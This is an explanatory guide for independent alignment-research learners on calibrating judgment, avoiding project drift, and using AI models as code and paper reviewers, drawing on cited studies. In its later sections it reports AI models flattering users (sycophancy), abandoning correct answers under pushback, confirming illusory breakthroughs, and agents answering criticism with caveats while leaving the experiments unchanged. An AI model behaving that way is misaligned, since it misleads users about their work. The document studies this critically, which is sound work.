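Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors in human judgment. Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who make good decisions in seconds without being able to explain them. They worked together to find out where they disagreed, and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. They concluded that a person's intuition deserves trust only if the signs she notices consistently predict what will happen and she has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Her confidence in an intuition isn't a reliable guide to whether it is right.

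By this standard, the skills of an alignment researcher differ a lot:

| What she is judging | Do the signs predict the outcome? | When does she find out? | How far can she trust a hunch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a program crashed | Yes | Within minutes | Quite far, after some practice |
| Whether a training run is healthy | Often | Soon if it fails, perhaps never if the bug is silent | Far enough to investigate a worry, but not to skip a check |
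| What an experiment will show | Partly | Within hours or days | It depends on her record |
| Which project will succeed | Weakly | After months | Not far |
| Whether a method would make deployed models safer | Unclear | Perhaps never | Hardly at all |

Kahneman and Klein also noted that experts may be skilled at some parts of their job and not others, without knowing which are which. A learner who has become good at debugging may feel just as sure about her choice of project, although she has had far less feedback on that.

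Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. A researcher who expects a certain layer to contain the answer, and keeps adjusting her probe until it finds the answer there, also produces the result she predicted.

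### Scoring her own forecasts

For the third row of the table, a learner can measure how good her judgment is. She phrases the prediction she writes down before each experiment as a statement that will turn out true or false, and adds the probability that it will be true. Afterwards she calculates the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

*Brier score* = the average of (*p* − *o*)²

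Here *p* is her probability and *o* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose that she makes five forecasts about her probe:

| Forecast | Probability | True? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| With shuffled labels, accuracy will be between 45% and 55% | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| I will get within 2 points of the published accuracy | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
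| One of the middle layers will do best | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| The probe will beat the text-only classifier by at least 5 points | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| It will get at least 80% on a second dataset | 70% | No | 0.49 |

The penalties add up to 1.3825, so her score is about 0.28, a little worse than if she had answered 50% every time. Her 80% forecast accounts for nearly half of the total penalty. Her probabilities averaged 75%, but only 60% of the statements were true, which would suggest overconfidence if the gap persisted.

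Five forecasts are too few to show whether it does. Even if her probabilities were exactly right and the outcomes independent, she would score this badly or worse about one time in six. To measure her calibration (the match between how confident she is and how often she is right), she needs enough forecasts to group them by confidence. Of 20 statements that she gave a 70% chance, about 14 should come true, but luck alone could make it anywhere from 10 to 18. At several experiments a day, she would have a useful record within a few weeks.

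The formula gives her the lowest expected penalty when she answers honestly. If she believes that something is 70% likely, answering 70% gives her an expected penalty of 0.21. Answering 100% to sound decisive raises it to 0.30, and answering 50% to be cautious raises it to 0.25. Small changes to the formula can remove this incentive. Becker and colleagues paid their expert forecasters according to squared error but never let the payment fall below zero, and they acknowledge that an honest answer doesn't always earn the most under this rule.

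She can also fool herself by forecasting only things that are nearly certain, which will earn her an excellent score and teach her nothing. And she has to word each forecast precisely enough that she can't argue about it later, because she will be the one deciding whether a vague one like "the probe works well" came true.

A good score shows that she can predict what her experiments will output, but not that the experiments are worth running or that she has interpreted them correctly. If she is sure that her probe will reach 90% and it does, the forecast counts as a success even if the probe is only detecting the length of the statements. Before she shows a write-up to someone who knows more than she does, she can also write down the probability that this person will find a mistake that changes the conclusion. She will collect far fewer of these forecasts, but they test her judgment of her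 own work much more directly.

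## How do solo projects drift, and how can the person notice in time?

A learner can predict the results of her experiments well and still spend half a year on a question that nobody needs answered. This usually happens gradually, through decisions that each seem sensible at the time.

In 2022, Hobbhahn sketched how he thinks a funded independent project usually goes. Someone excited about alignment has an idea and writes a proposal. A reviewer with general knowledge of the field finds it plausible and approves the grant. The researcher makes some progress, then runs into larger obstacles than expected and reduces the scope to get around them. The smaller project is still too ambitious, so the researcher picks one part of the original question. By then the money is running out, so they publish the unfinished work. Readers praise the effort and the preliminary findings, but the researcher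 is privately dissatisfied and moves on.

Hobbhahn offered this as a guess, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. It's still useful because nobody in it does anything obviously foolish.

### How a question shrinks

Researchers narrow their questions all the time, and often should. But it's easy to compare each new version only with the one before it. Suppose a learner wants to know whether a probe can catch a chat model lying:

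| Week | Her question | Why she changed it | Who could use the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can a probe detect when a chat model lies? | | Developers who want to monitor their models |
| 5 | Can it detect lies about capital cities? | Lies on other topics were too hard to label | Researchers deciding whether to try harder topics |
| 9 | Does it work better at layer 12 or layer 16? | The accuracy varied a lot between layers | Someone continuing this project |

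By week 9 she has a question she can answer, but only someone continuing the project could use the answer, and she is about to stop.

A supervisor might have stepped in around week 5. Neel Nanda considers pressing the researchers he mentors to change direction one of the most valuable things he does for them. He can do this without being cleverer than they are, because he hasn't spent nine weeks on the project and has seen many others get stuck.

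Those nine weeks are a sunk cost, meaning she can't get them back whatever she does next. People tend to let time already spent influence them anyway. Suppose she has spent ten weeks on a project and thinks four more would give her a 20% chance of a useful result. A new project would take six weeks and have a 50% chance. Continuing gives her 5 percentage points per week and switching gives her about 8, so she should switch. The ten weeks matter only through what she still has from them, such as working code, which is why she needs just four more weeks to finish.

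An independent researcher also loses more by stopping than a student does. A PhD student who drops a project is still working toward a degree, but Hobbhahn points out that independent researchers get no certificate unless they make their own by publishing. If she drops the project, she may have nothing to show for the ten weeks, so a weak write-up can look better than none.

### Too little reading, or too much

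Some of the obstacles in Hobbhahn's sketch probably surprise people because they don't know the earlier work. Someone who had built a dataset of lies could have told the learner in week 1 that lies are hard to label.

A person working alone can spend too long reading before she starts. Hobbhahn has met people who want to understand all the other work on a topic before they begin, or who think they have to finish every paper they open. Nanda sees the same habit in people with an academic background, who may read for months before writing any code. He recommends that beginners in interpretability spend at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours, on the basics, and learn the rest through small projects.

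Reading feels productive and is hard to fail at, so someone working alone gets no sign that it's time to stop. She also can't tell which parts of a paper matter until she has a problem of her own. One beginner told Nanda that he kept reading instead of acting even with career advice. He would read an article recommending one direction, follow a link to another recommending something else, and end up doing much less than if he had just tried something.

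Hobbhahn thinks the best approach is often to alternate messily between skimming papers and working on the project. How much to read first depends on how much time a mistake would waste. A researcher who repeats someone's work in a three-day practice project has lost nothing, because the goal was to practice. Before a three-month project, she should at least search for earlier attempts.

### A plan that someone else can read

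Before starting, Hobbhahn recommends writing two or three pages that answer basic questions. What is the goal? How would success help? What are the concrete steps, and how does the project relate to other research? Then she should show the document to someone more experienced. (Finding that person is a problem in itself.)

The learner shouldn't expect detailed comments from a busy researcher. Hobbhahn suggests aiming to find out only whether a more senior person thinks the project is worthwhile and feasible for someone working independently. An experienced reader may be able to answer that in fifteen minutes, and if the answer is no, the learner will have lost a few days of writing instead of three months of work.

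If she sends the plan too early, she'll get objections she could have thought of herself, but waiting too long may mean she spends weeks on something the reader knows won't work.

She can also use the plan to track how much she has narrowed her question. Each time she narrows it, she can add a sentence on what she would learn about the question on page one by answering the narrower one. In the example, she would have struggled to write that sentence in week 9.

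### A stopping rule

To decide whether to continue a project, Hobbhahn asks how likely further exploration is to change his final decision. He often realizes early that a project wouldn't be worth it even if it succeeded, and drops it. A learner can ask at any time, without running anything, what anyone would do differently if the next experiment gave the best possible result.

She will answer more honestly before she has started, when she has no weeks to defend. The analysis plan described earlier fixed what would count as evidence for her hypothesis. A stopping rule fixes how much of her time the hypothesis gets. For the project on lying, she might write:

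| Item | What she writes on day 1 |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a probe trained on simple true and false statements tell when a chat model lies on instruction? |
| Time limit | Ten working days |
| Continue if | The probe sorts at least 70% of 300 new answers correctly (half of them lies) and beats a text-only classifier by at least 5 points |
| Stop if | It misses either target, or I still have no measurement I trust on day 10 |
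| Extension | Three days, once, and only to fix a bug I can already reproduce |
| Narrowing | Allowed once. If I want to narrow the question again, the project ends |
| After stopping | One day to write up what I tried, and one hour to review it |

On day 10 the probe gets 64% and the text-only classifier gets 61%. She has several ideas to try, such as another layer, a larger model or a cleaner set of lies. Each would take only a day, but if she tried enough of them, one might well pass 70% by luck. Following her rule, she stops and writes a page about what she found.

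The rule will sometimes be wrong. If the probe's real accuracy were 72%, she would still measure less than 70% about one time in five with only 300 test answers. So she should write only that this probe didn't do well enough to justify spending more time on it, not that probes can't detect lies.

Nobody makes her follow the rule, and she can talk herself into another extension, just as she can into another layer. Showing the rule to someone on day 1 may help.

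### Changing course by default

Nanda suggests deciding even faster on practice projects that last a few days. If a learner has found nothing in two hours, she should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends she can pick another problem. For larger projects, he recommends sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, she moves on unless the project seems truly promising.

The default matters because most sprints end without a clear result. Suppose a project is hopeless, but each two-week sprint has only a 30% chance of making this obvious. If she continues whenever she is unsure, she will spend an average of 3.3 sprints (1 ÷ 0.3), or almost seven weeks, on it, compared with two weeks if she moves on whenever she is unsure.

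But she will also drop good projects that start slowly. If only half of her good projects look clearly promising after one sprint, she will abandon the other half.

This usually works well for a beginner, because she learns something from each attempt and doesn't yet depend on any of them succeeding. It works badly for someone with one unusual idea that needs a year, and it can also be wrong for a replication. Matthew Rahtz was stuck for a couple of months before he found his normalization bug, and under Nanda's default he would have given up long before that. But unlike someone testing a new idea, he knew from the paper that the method could work, so he had good reason to think the fault was his own and that he could find it.

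### A review after each project

Nanda recommends that a researcher spend at least an hour after a practice project reviewing what she tried, what worked, what mistakes she made and what she would do differently. In longer projects, he recommends doing this after every sprint, before deciding whether to continue.

The review is worth an hour because she rarely finds out how a project turned out. The plan helps here too, because it records what she believed at the start. Without it, she might falsely remember that she had always suspected the lies would be hard to label. After five or six reviews, she can look for recurring causes. If she chose a dataset she couldn't label for three out of five projects, she can check for that next time.

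Because she is reviewing her own work, though, she will catch some mistakes more easily than others. She can see from her notes that she spent six days on a plot nobody needed, but it's much harder for her to see that the question wasn't worth asking. This advice also comes from experienced researchers, not from a trial comparing people who followed it with people who didn't.

### Losing touch with the field

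People who fund independent researchers also worry about longer projects. In the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021), Daniel Eth explained why he supported a third grant for Tegan McCaslin, an independent AI forecasting researcher. He thought the largest danger of long-term independent research was "becoming detached from the actual concerns of a field" and so producing almost nothing of value. He also mentioned weak feedback loops, both for individual projects and for the researcher's skills, and the difficulty of getting others to notice good work.

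Eth thought McCaslin had avoided the danger through good judgment and knowledge of her area, but still advised her to share unfinished work more widely. His colleague Adam Gleave wrote in the same report that he sets a fairly high bar for long-term independent research, because it is hard to be productive in isolation. These are the opinions of two people who read many applications, and neither counted how many grantees drifted.

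A learner can lose touch with current research even if she follows the published literature carefully. Nanda warned in September 2025 that interpretability has fads. Researchers pursue a method for a year or so, make some progress, discover its limits and move on. The papers and tutorials stay online, but few researchers publicly say that they have moved on. A newcomer catching up on the literature can easily mistake what excited researchers last year for a current open question.

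His most recent example was incremental work on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features. He meant papers, including some of his own, that slightly improve the design or apply the method to a task just to see what happens. He thought this work made sense while sparse autoencoders still might have transformed the field, but in his view they hadn't. He still encouraged people to use them as a tool or a baseline, and to try substantially different ways of finding features.

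His team at Google DeepMind gave its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations with few active features. That measure improved, but the researchers didn't know how accurate the reproduction needed to be, or what the improvement would let anyone do. If the features were meaningful, a classifier built on a few of them should hold up better on unfamiliar data. The team learned far more from testing this prediction, which mostly failed.

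This team drifted despite having excellent colleagues, so company isn't enough to prevent drift. They concluded that they had needed a "proxy task", an objective test that would change their minds about whether they were getting closer to their real goal. They also approve of exploring out of curiosity, if the researcher sets a time limit and then checks the findings on such a task.

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected that asking in advance how work will have an impact steers people away from important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critic argues that researchers who try both to understand a model and to improve a score will end up putting the score first. *Balancing Rigor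 and Utility* supports the team's change of direction, but warns that the harder people optimize for a proxy task, the more likely that task is to drift from the goal.

These critics object to the team's broader approach, which is different from defending small refinements to sparse autoencoders. Nanda allowed that he might be wrong about particular directions, and his list will go out of date too. A learner can check for herself by looking up what the people who wrote her favorite paper have worked on since. If they have all moved to something else, she should find out why before spending three months on an extension. This hardly matters for a first practice project, because she can learn to run experiments just as well on an abandoned topic as on a current one.

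### The case for working apart

John Wentworth has worked on alignment independently for years, supported by grants. He argues that the field suits independent work unusually well because researchers don't yet know the right way to think about its problems, let alone the answers. He thinks it therefore needs people who form their own view of what the key problems are and aren't committed to senior researchers' strategies. His argument is about conceptual work, such as his own on whether AI systems will naturally learn the same concepts that people use, and it applies much less to someone comparing probes.

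Adam Shimi made a related argument in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). Most newcomers to conceptual research learn from established researchers and absorb their assumptions along with their skills, which makes it hard to explore a very different approach later. But newcomers who start alone get almost no feedback, so they struggle to stay motivated or to know whether their work is relevant.

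He tried to solve both problems with Refine, a three-month program at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Participants developed their own ideas instead of working on a mentor's agenda, and they discussed each idea's assumptions, interesting parts and limits with Shimi. If they saw a clear way to extend an idea, they continued with it. Otherwise they wrote something about it and started another.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) describes a program meant to produce researchers with radically different agendas. By that standard, Shimi, who ran it, counted no successes among the five participants. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. A third was still developing an idea, the fourth had found a project to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to build more skills first. All five said they would highly recommend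 the program.

Shimi partly blamed his recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups where people already thought alike, so he was never going to get a linguist or a sociologist. Five people without a comparison group can't prove much, but the result suggests that avoiding conventional mentors for three months isn't enough to make someone original. A learner who has spent a year reading the same forums as everybody else may have absorbed their assumptions even without a mentor.

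People also defend long solitary work with examples from the history of science. In a discussion with Wentworth, one commenter said that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first idea of relativity to the special theory, and nearly gave up the week before he found it. A two-week sprint would not have helped him. Someone else objected that such examples leave out people who were just as obsessed with ideas that led nowhere. Einstein also wasn't isolated. He sent more than 14,500 letters over his life and received more than 16,200, though the person who cited these figures didn't know how many were about physics.

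Wentworth expects independent researchers to read a lot of other people's work. He also expects them to put a lot of effort into explaining why they chose their problem and tools, because nobody shares their starting point.

### Telling independence from drift

For the first few months, a productive solo project and a drifting one can look the same. In both cases the researcher has few results and few readers. Even complete conviction doesn't help to tell them apart, since beginners are often convinced of bad ideas.

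A more informative sign is how much she knows about the people she disagrees with. Suppose two learners are refining sparse autoencoders. One has read the negative results, thinks poor training data caused them, and has designed an experiment that could prove her wrong. The other hasn't heard of them. Only the first is pursuing an independent research direction, even if she turns out to be mistaken.

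Wentworth recommends a similar exercise, based on questions the mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? He thinks the most common mistake people make when entering this kind of research is having no idea what the main obstacles are or how their work would address them. Someone who has drifted can often describe her latest experiment in detail but can't connect it to any of these problems.

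She can also check whether her ideas are still changing. After three months without a result, a productive researcher should be able to name things she used to believe about the problem and explain what changed her mind. If she has only collected more examples that fit her original idea, she may be making the same mistake as the people in the card problem who turn over a card that can't break the rule.

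Even a slow idea needs a time limit, though a longer one. When someone asked Wentworth whether eight weeks would be enough to try this kind of research and apply for a grant, he suggested twelve to sixteen. He also said that explaining the thinking behind the work would matter more to the application than the results.

The Long-Term Future Fund had to make the same judgment about Wentworth himself when he applied for $35,000 in 2021. Evan Hubinger, who assessed the application, found the project exciting but wrote that he would have supported it even if he hadn't. He thought researchers who have already done good work should get "a sort of tenure" so that they can follow ideas that others don't find promising. A beginner has no such record, which is a good reason to start with shorter projects and spend less of her week on the unusual idea.

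She can get outside evidence on the unusual idea without letting other people choose it for her. Wentworth and Hubinger once compared how they would judge grant applications. They expected to rank them very differently but to mostly agree on which ones were good enough to fund. Wentworth explained that a project can deserve money if it would be valuable on some plausible view of the problem, even one the judge thinks is probably wrong. So she should write down her own view before hearing anyone else's, then ask experienced readers whether they can see any way the work could turn out to be useful. Many of them may think she is wrong. She has probably drifted if she has explained the work clearly and none of them can see how it could be useful.

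## Can an AI model replace the missing reviewer?

A learner who can't find an experienced reader can ask an AI model to find bugs in her code, criticize her write-up, or tell her whether an idea deserves three months of her time, and it will answer within minutes. Researchers have tested models on all three tasks and found them much better at checking code and papers than at judging ideas.

A checker's recall is the share of faulty items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound items it wrongly flags. She needs to know both to judge a checker, because one that flags everything has perfect recall.

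### Checking code

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured both on short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Dong kept 110 functions that passed a visible set of tests but failed a larger hidden set, and 150 that passed both sets. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from a different developer, then read each function with its description and the visible tests, and reported any problem serious enough to block the function.

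One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty functions. Eight separate readings caught 30.0%, counting a function as caught if any reading flagged it, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, caught 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty functions than Terra when each had four readings, and raised about as many false alarms.

Dong also tested scientific code, using research problems with tests that scientists had written. Here one reading flagged 61.7% of 81 faulty programs and 19.8% of 150 correct ones. Suppose a learner has 100 scripts, of which 20 are faulty. At Dong's rates, she would get roughly this:

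| | Faulty scripts flagged | Correct scripts flagged | Faulty scripts missed | Chance that an unflagged script is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific code, one reading | 12 | 16 | 8 | 11% |
| Scientific code, eight readings | 15 | 29 | 5 | 10% |
| General code that had passed visible tests, eight readings | 6 | 13 | 14 | 17% |

When a model reads each scientific script once, it flags 28 scripts, fewer than half of which are faulty. If it finds nothing wrong with a script, the chance that the script is faulty falls from 20% to 11%, which is useful but no reason to stop checking. Having the model read each script seven more times catches two or three more faulty scripts but adds 13 false alarms.

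The results for general code are worse, probably in part because those functions had already passed some tests, so the easy bugs were gone. A learner who has checked her starting loss and shuffled her labels has also removed the easy bugs, so her remaining bugs may be closer to those in the bottom row.

The learner's description of the task also affects the results. Dong first gave the model the whole research problem, although each program solved only one step of it. With eight readings, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, in some cases because they didn't solve the rest of the problem. When Dong named the step, that share fell to 36.0%, but recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. In the general code, three models all missed 57 of the faulty functions. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the description didn't settle what the function should return. So the learner should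 tell the model what the code is meant to do, for example "This should read the activations at the last real token of each statement, never at padding", rather than ask "Is this code right?"

Dong's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher. Models rated whatever couldn't be checked by running the code, and some of the scientific tests reject correct programs. The rates are therefore rough, and they come from small programs that a single model wrote.

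Models also miss some faults that a few lines of code would find. Dong gave the same model small data tables with planted faults. It detected some mixed units and swapped columns, but none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 with a shuffled target column, which is the same fault as training a probe on shuffled labels.

On the other hand, the model caught 23 of 25 results that were wrong in the same way in the log, the results file and the report. A program that compared these files caught none, because they all agreed. The model usually caught them by working out the answer from the code. In one case it got 1 where the report gave 1000.

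Another approach is to ask a model about one known mistake at a time. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a free tool that does this for 66 mistakes, such as using the test data to calculate how to rescale the training data. The model is small and runs on the user's own computer. The tool was right 97.7% of the time on examples written for it, but on code from a fresh set of published papers, another model judged only 54% of its warnings valid, and only 11% of those about training code. On notebooks that people had labeled, it found every case of the rescaling mistake but didn't detect overlap between training and test data. A learner who saw no warning about leakage could therefore still have near-duplicates of her training data in her test set.

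Someone replicating a paper also wants to know where its code differs from its text. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real discrepancies, mostly in AI papers, that people had reported on GitHub or found while reproducing the work. In one, the paper described multiplying by one number and adding another, while the code first squeezed both numbers into the range from 0 to 1. The best of 22 models found 46.7% of the discrepancies. The discrepancies that models reported were usually real, but the models had particular trouble finding steps in the code that the paper left out. A replicator most needs to know about these steps because she can't learn them from the paper.

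### Reviewing a write-up

By some measures, a model can criticize a finished paper as well as a human reviewer can. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

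GPT-5.2 got 60.0% on a score combining all three, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were about level with the best human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human had made.

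Part of this advantage may come from the instructions. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine and presumably included more small points. The papers also came from professional scientists outside AI, so a beginner's draft about a probe might get a different review.

Unlike the human reviewers, the AI reviewers often misunderstood the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material in long papers, and treated minor problems as serious. The criticisms of two AI reviewers also overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two humans, even though the three models came from different companies. A learner who asks all three will therefore get less varied criticism than she would from three people.

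In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) studied work closer to a learner's own. For 72 projects by graduate students in a time series course, each with its code, they compared reviews by four AI agents with instructor-checked reviews by other students. All four agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had different instructions. On average, each agent found only about a third of the weaknesses the human reviewers found.

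The agents found many other problems, especially silent bugs. In one type, the program ran the main calculation on simulated data instead of real data, which made the reported result meaningless. In others, it loaded the data in reverse order or used different settings from those in the text. Lee and colleagues call these findings plausible but didn't measure how many were false alarms.

The human reviewers raised 271 problems that all four agents missed:

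| What the problem concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| The argument, such as a conclusion that didn't follow | 79 |
| What the statistical results meant | 77 |
| Figures, tables and notation | 60 |
| How to improve the model | 40 |
| Knowledge of the subject or the data | 15 |

So the agents were best at reading the code line by line, which is where a solo learner most lacks a reviewer. They were worse at noticing when a correct number doesn't support the claim built on it, which is the mistake she makes with the probe that detects length.

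She can partly correct for this with a checklist. In one semester, an agent with a guide to good practice pointed out in about 13 of 16 projects that the students hadn't compared their model with a simple baseline. The agent without the guide never made this criticism. But the guided agent focused less on coding errors, and its overlap with the human reviews hardly changed. She may therefore get better reviews by asking about the code, the baselines and the argument separately.

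Models are quite reliable at catching plain errors, such as a wrong formula or a number in the text that doesn't match the table. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for these errors in 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.66 per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The researchers checked 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and GPT-5 found 60% of them.

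If a learner's draft contains five such errors, she can expect this kind of checker to find about three. Most of the errors in the published papers were minor, but these numbers give her another reason to doubt a paper when her replication doesn't match it. The researchers told the checker to ignore experimental design and novelty, so it could approve every number in her write-up without checking whether the probe measures truth.

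### Judging an idea

A learner can run her code to check whether a bug reported by a model is real. She has no such test when the model calls her idea promising, and it may only be agreeing with her or flattering her, a tendency called sycophancy.

How much models flatter depends on the kind of question. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often models praised an answer more than it deserved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 0.3% of responses about chemistry and 1.3% about economics, where the questions had fixed answers, but in 41.9% about moral reasoning. GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning. The models mostly praised the answer rather than the person, for example by calling it strong and nuanced, which a learner could easily mistake for a judgment of quality. The study didn't test research ideas, but like moral questions, they have no fixed answers, so models will probably flatter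 her more about them than about code.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models became sycophantic when users simply said what they believed, and that claiming to be an expert made almost no difference. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that models give in more to an opinion stated with "I think" than to the same opinion in the third person. Models may also abandon a correct answer when the user only asks, "Are you sure?"

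These findings don't establish a single rate of sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways researchers measure it and noted that studies don't check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

A model that never flattered anyone might still be a poor judge of research. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small follow-up experiments, rank them, and predict which would succeed. Another agent then tried to run all 415 experiments. The models' top choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than random picks would, but Kanke couldn't show that they did better than always choosing the experiment the model had written down first. AI models also judged which experiments were valuable, so this is weak evidence about what an experienced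 researcher would have chosen.

Models also differ from researchers in the ideas they produce. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers in four areas later published. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches, and they matched the researchers' ideas only 18% as well as other researchers did. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI judged that the AI proposals fell furthest behind the real papers in their chance of success. The AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so the models don't seem to have found good ideas that researchers had overlooked.

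Training might improve models' judgment of research ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained to predict which of two ideas would give better results did better at this than leading general models. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model to judge ideas using papers' citations, and its judgment carried over to later years and to fields it hadn't seen.

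But citations are a doubtful guide in a field with the fads Neel Nanda describes. A judge trained on citations could easily recommend another refinement of sparse autoencoders. A learner using an ordinary chat model also doesn't have one of these specially trained judges.

### Breakthroughs that aren't real

At its worst, flattery convinces someone that they have made a major discovery. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, is written for people who believe they have made one with a chatbot's help. They have often had a long conversation in which the model's replies confirmed the breakthrough, and have never published peer-reviewed work in the area. The idea often combines several fields and uses new terminology. The replies may even have included the claim that the person's doubts show the discovery is valid.

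A solo learner in alignment fits some of this description just by being a beginner who talks to AI models about AI. Fitting it doesn't show that her result is false, but it is a good reason to follow the post's advice on checking:

1. **Ask a model that hasn't seen the idea.** She opens a new account, or turns off memory and personalization, and decides how much weight she will give the answer before she reads it. She attaches a document with her evidence and asks whether the project is valid and new, whether the math is right, and whether it is real research or the work of someone who has been fooled. The prompt doesn't mention who wrote it.
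2. **Test it.** She states a specific claim with numbers, designs an experiment that could prove it false, publishes her prediction in advance, and runs the experiment.
3. **Show it to people.** She writes the shortest, clearest version she can, links to the data and the earlier checks, and politely asks for comments, without saying how important it is. (Some forums restrict AI-written posts.)

If the new model criticizes her work, she will want to show the criticism to the model that helped her. eggsyntax warns against this, because a model that misled her once will probably do it again by arguing that the criticism is wrong. The new model may start misleading her too if she talks to it for long enough.

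One commenter objected to the testing step, pointing out that people can do good science without a hypothesis, for example by building equipment or collecting observations. The commenter thought it more important to ask whether someone knows the current state of the field. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but worried that readers who had been fooled would treat any exception as applying to them.

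Asking a new model isn't fully reliable either. One reader tried the suggested prompt on an old essay draft about aging. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it masterful, while Claude Opus 4.1 rated its novelty 2 out of 10. Newer models may disagree less, but someone who had asked only Gemini would have come away more confident.

### Agents that did the whole project

Some learners might have an AI agent do the research instead of reviewing theirs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents can do this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the questions behind two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional money for computing. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. Researchers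 who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

The agents read the literature, fixed broken servers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Both papers still got clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had started with ideas much like those of the original authors, but dropped them after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

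Other AI reviewers gave the agents feedback during the project. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most serious. But it mixed these with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all alike. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the experiments. One external review tool, more lenient than the rest, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight.

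A person working alone can make the same mistakes. She can fix eleven of twelve criticisms in an afternoon and tell herself that the twelfth, which requires new data, can wait for future work. The rejections don't show that the AI reviewers can recognize good research either. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a tool that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

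Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but the researchers haven't yet reported results for newer models such as Opus 5.

### How to get harder criticism

The simplest change is to present the work as someone else's. The learner can write, "Here is a draft by a student. Which of its claims does the evidence support?" instead of "I think my probe detects truth. What do you think?" She should use a fresh session, because the old one already reveals which answer she hopes for.

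Telling a model not to flatter her is less reliable. *SWAY* (2026) found that this instruction made Llama agree with users more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and became more likely to disagree than without it. If she demands harsh criticism, she may get it whether or not the work deserves it. She can check by asking one session why the result is probably right and another why it is probably wrong. If both answers are equally convincing, the model can argue either side well, and she has learned little about her result.

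A model from a different developer may also help, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. In Dong's study, the small model that had written the scientific programs caught far fewer of their faults than the other developer's model did. But the small model was also weaker and raised fewer false alarms, so the difference may have little to do with who made each model.

Models tend to list a serious flaw among small ones, where it is easy to miss, so she should ask for the single strongest objection and an experiment that would settle it. For the probe, she could ask, "How could this accuracy be real if the model has no representation of truth?" A current model would quite likely mention statement length, a well-known problem with this kind of dataset. She could then compare the average lengths of the true and false statements in a minute, even if she had never thought of length herself.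 If four out of five suggested explanations are wrong, she has lost very little time.

She should also run a test for every bug that the model claims to find, instead of arguing with it or asking if it is sure. For example:

| What the model claims | How she tests it | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| The code reads padding in shorter statements | Prints the token at that position | True |
| The labels are one row out of step | Prints 20 statements with their labels | False |
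| The test data affects how the inputs are rescaled | Rescales using the training data only, then reruns | True, but accuracy changes by only 0.2 points |
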